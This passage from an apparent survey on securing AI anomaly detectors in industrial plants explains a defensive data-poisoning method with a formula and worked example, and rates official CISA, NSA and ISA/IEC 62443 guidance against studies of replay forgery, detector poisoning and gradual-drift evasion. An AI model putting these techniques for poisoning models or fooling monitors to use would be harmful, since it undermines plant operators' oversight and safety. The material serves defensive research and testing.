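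The case study's results come from a simulated grid, although the survey presents it as grounded in a real-world deployment. A more serious problem is that the case study assumes an attacker who has the system's secret keys but not the frequency readings. Mains frequency is almost the same across a whole connected grid, and the researchers measured it with a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer. An attacker with access to a wall socket on the same grid could take the same readings. The method is better suited to catching replays and forgeries from outside the grid, and the survey recommends it for monitoring, where a delay of seconds is acceptable.

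### Poisoning the attacker's data

To forge consistent readings, attackers first have to learn how the plant behaves, often by recording its traffic and training a model on it. *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues, 2026) proposes corrupting the data they record. A less accurate model makes the later attack harder to hide.

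The defender trains 30 neural networks to predict the plant's output, each from a different random start. For every reading in the two seconds after a change of setting, the defender calculates which direction of change would most increase each network's error, then averages the results. Let G be the average for one reading and ε the largest change allowed. Then

change to the reading = ε × G / (largest G in the window, ignoring signs)

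If four readings have averages of 4, −2, 1 and −0.5 and ε is 0.1, the changes are 0.1, −0.05, 0.025 and −0.0125. The defender can apply only the largest quarter of these changes, here the first, and leave the other three readings unchanged.

Fernandes and colleagues tested this on a simulated electric motor that switched between standing still and turning at 1 radian per second. They trained 30 new networks on the poisoned recordings, as an attacker would, and measured each network's largest error on clean data. Across 12 settings, the designed poison typically caused a little over twice as much error as random noise of the same strength. Against N4SID, a standard method for fitting linear models, it caused about nine times as much. Changing only a quarter of the readings worked nearly as well as changing all of them.

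The comparison slightly favours the new method because the researchers left out eight models with extreme errors, all caused by random noise. They also assumed that the attacker's networks have the same design as the defender's. The poison follows the same pattern after every change of setting, so an attacker who lines up the recordings and averages them might notice it.

The experiment did not measure how much the poison would impair control of the motor. The researchers added the poison to finished recordings, so the motor's controller never reacted to it. In a live plant, a false speed reading of 1.1 instead of 1 could lead the controller to slow a motor that was running correctly. Fernandes and colleagues therefore intend the method for decoys, which are fake plants that defenders set up for intruders to find. The method helps only if the intruder believes that the decoy behaves like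 the real plant. The study measured the attacker's prediction error but did not test whether a detector would catch the resulting attack more often.

### What official guidance asks for and what has evidence behind it

The recommendations from CISA and its partners in December 2025 are voluntary. They note that current international technical standards for AI are broadly aimed at office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

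The ISA/IEC 62443 standards cover the security of industrial control systems, with or without AI. Plants that follow them group equipment with similar security needs into zones, keep safety equipment in separate zones, and control the connections between zones. Each zone has a target security level, from 1 for protection against casual or accidental misuse to 4 for protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources. The standards also call for controllers that can set their outputs to a predetermined state when an attack prevents normal operation. These measures restrict what an intruder can reach after deceiving a detector, but they can't verify readings.

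Researchers have tested some of the official demands, though mostly in studies with other aims.

| Demand | Who makes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Check the AI's output against other sensors | CISA | Partly supported. In tests by Erba and colleagues, replayed readings set off more alarms unless the attacker forged nearly all the sensors. |
| Keep a person in the loop | CISA | Mixed. Bono's analysts resisted false alarms but often accepted false all-clears. |
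| Combine several different models | NSA | Partly supported. Kravchik and colleagues needed far more poison to defeat two detectors together than either alone. |
| Treat gradual change as probable drift | NSA | Contradicted by the Boiling Frog experiments. |
| Sign training data and check it before use | NSA | The cryptography is well established, but the guidance reports no trial on a plant's detector. |
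| Use one-time codes on sensitive calls | NSA | No results from plant operators in the voice studies. NCITE has planned experiments on countermeasures. |
| Put safety equipment in a separate zone | ISA/IEC 62443 | Triton showed the danger of an intruder reaching it, which is not a test of the rule. |

CISA and its partners want plants to test AI systems on separate equipment before using them in production. Engineers could use the same equipment to test the other safeguards. They would forge a tank's level readings until the detector accepts them, then check whether the water balance raises an alarm and the float switch stops the pump.
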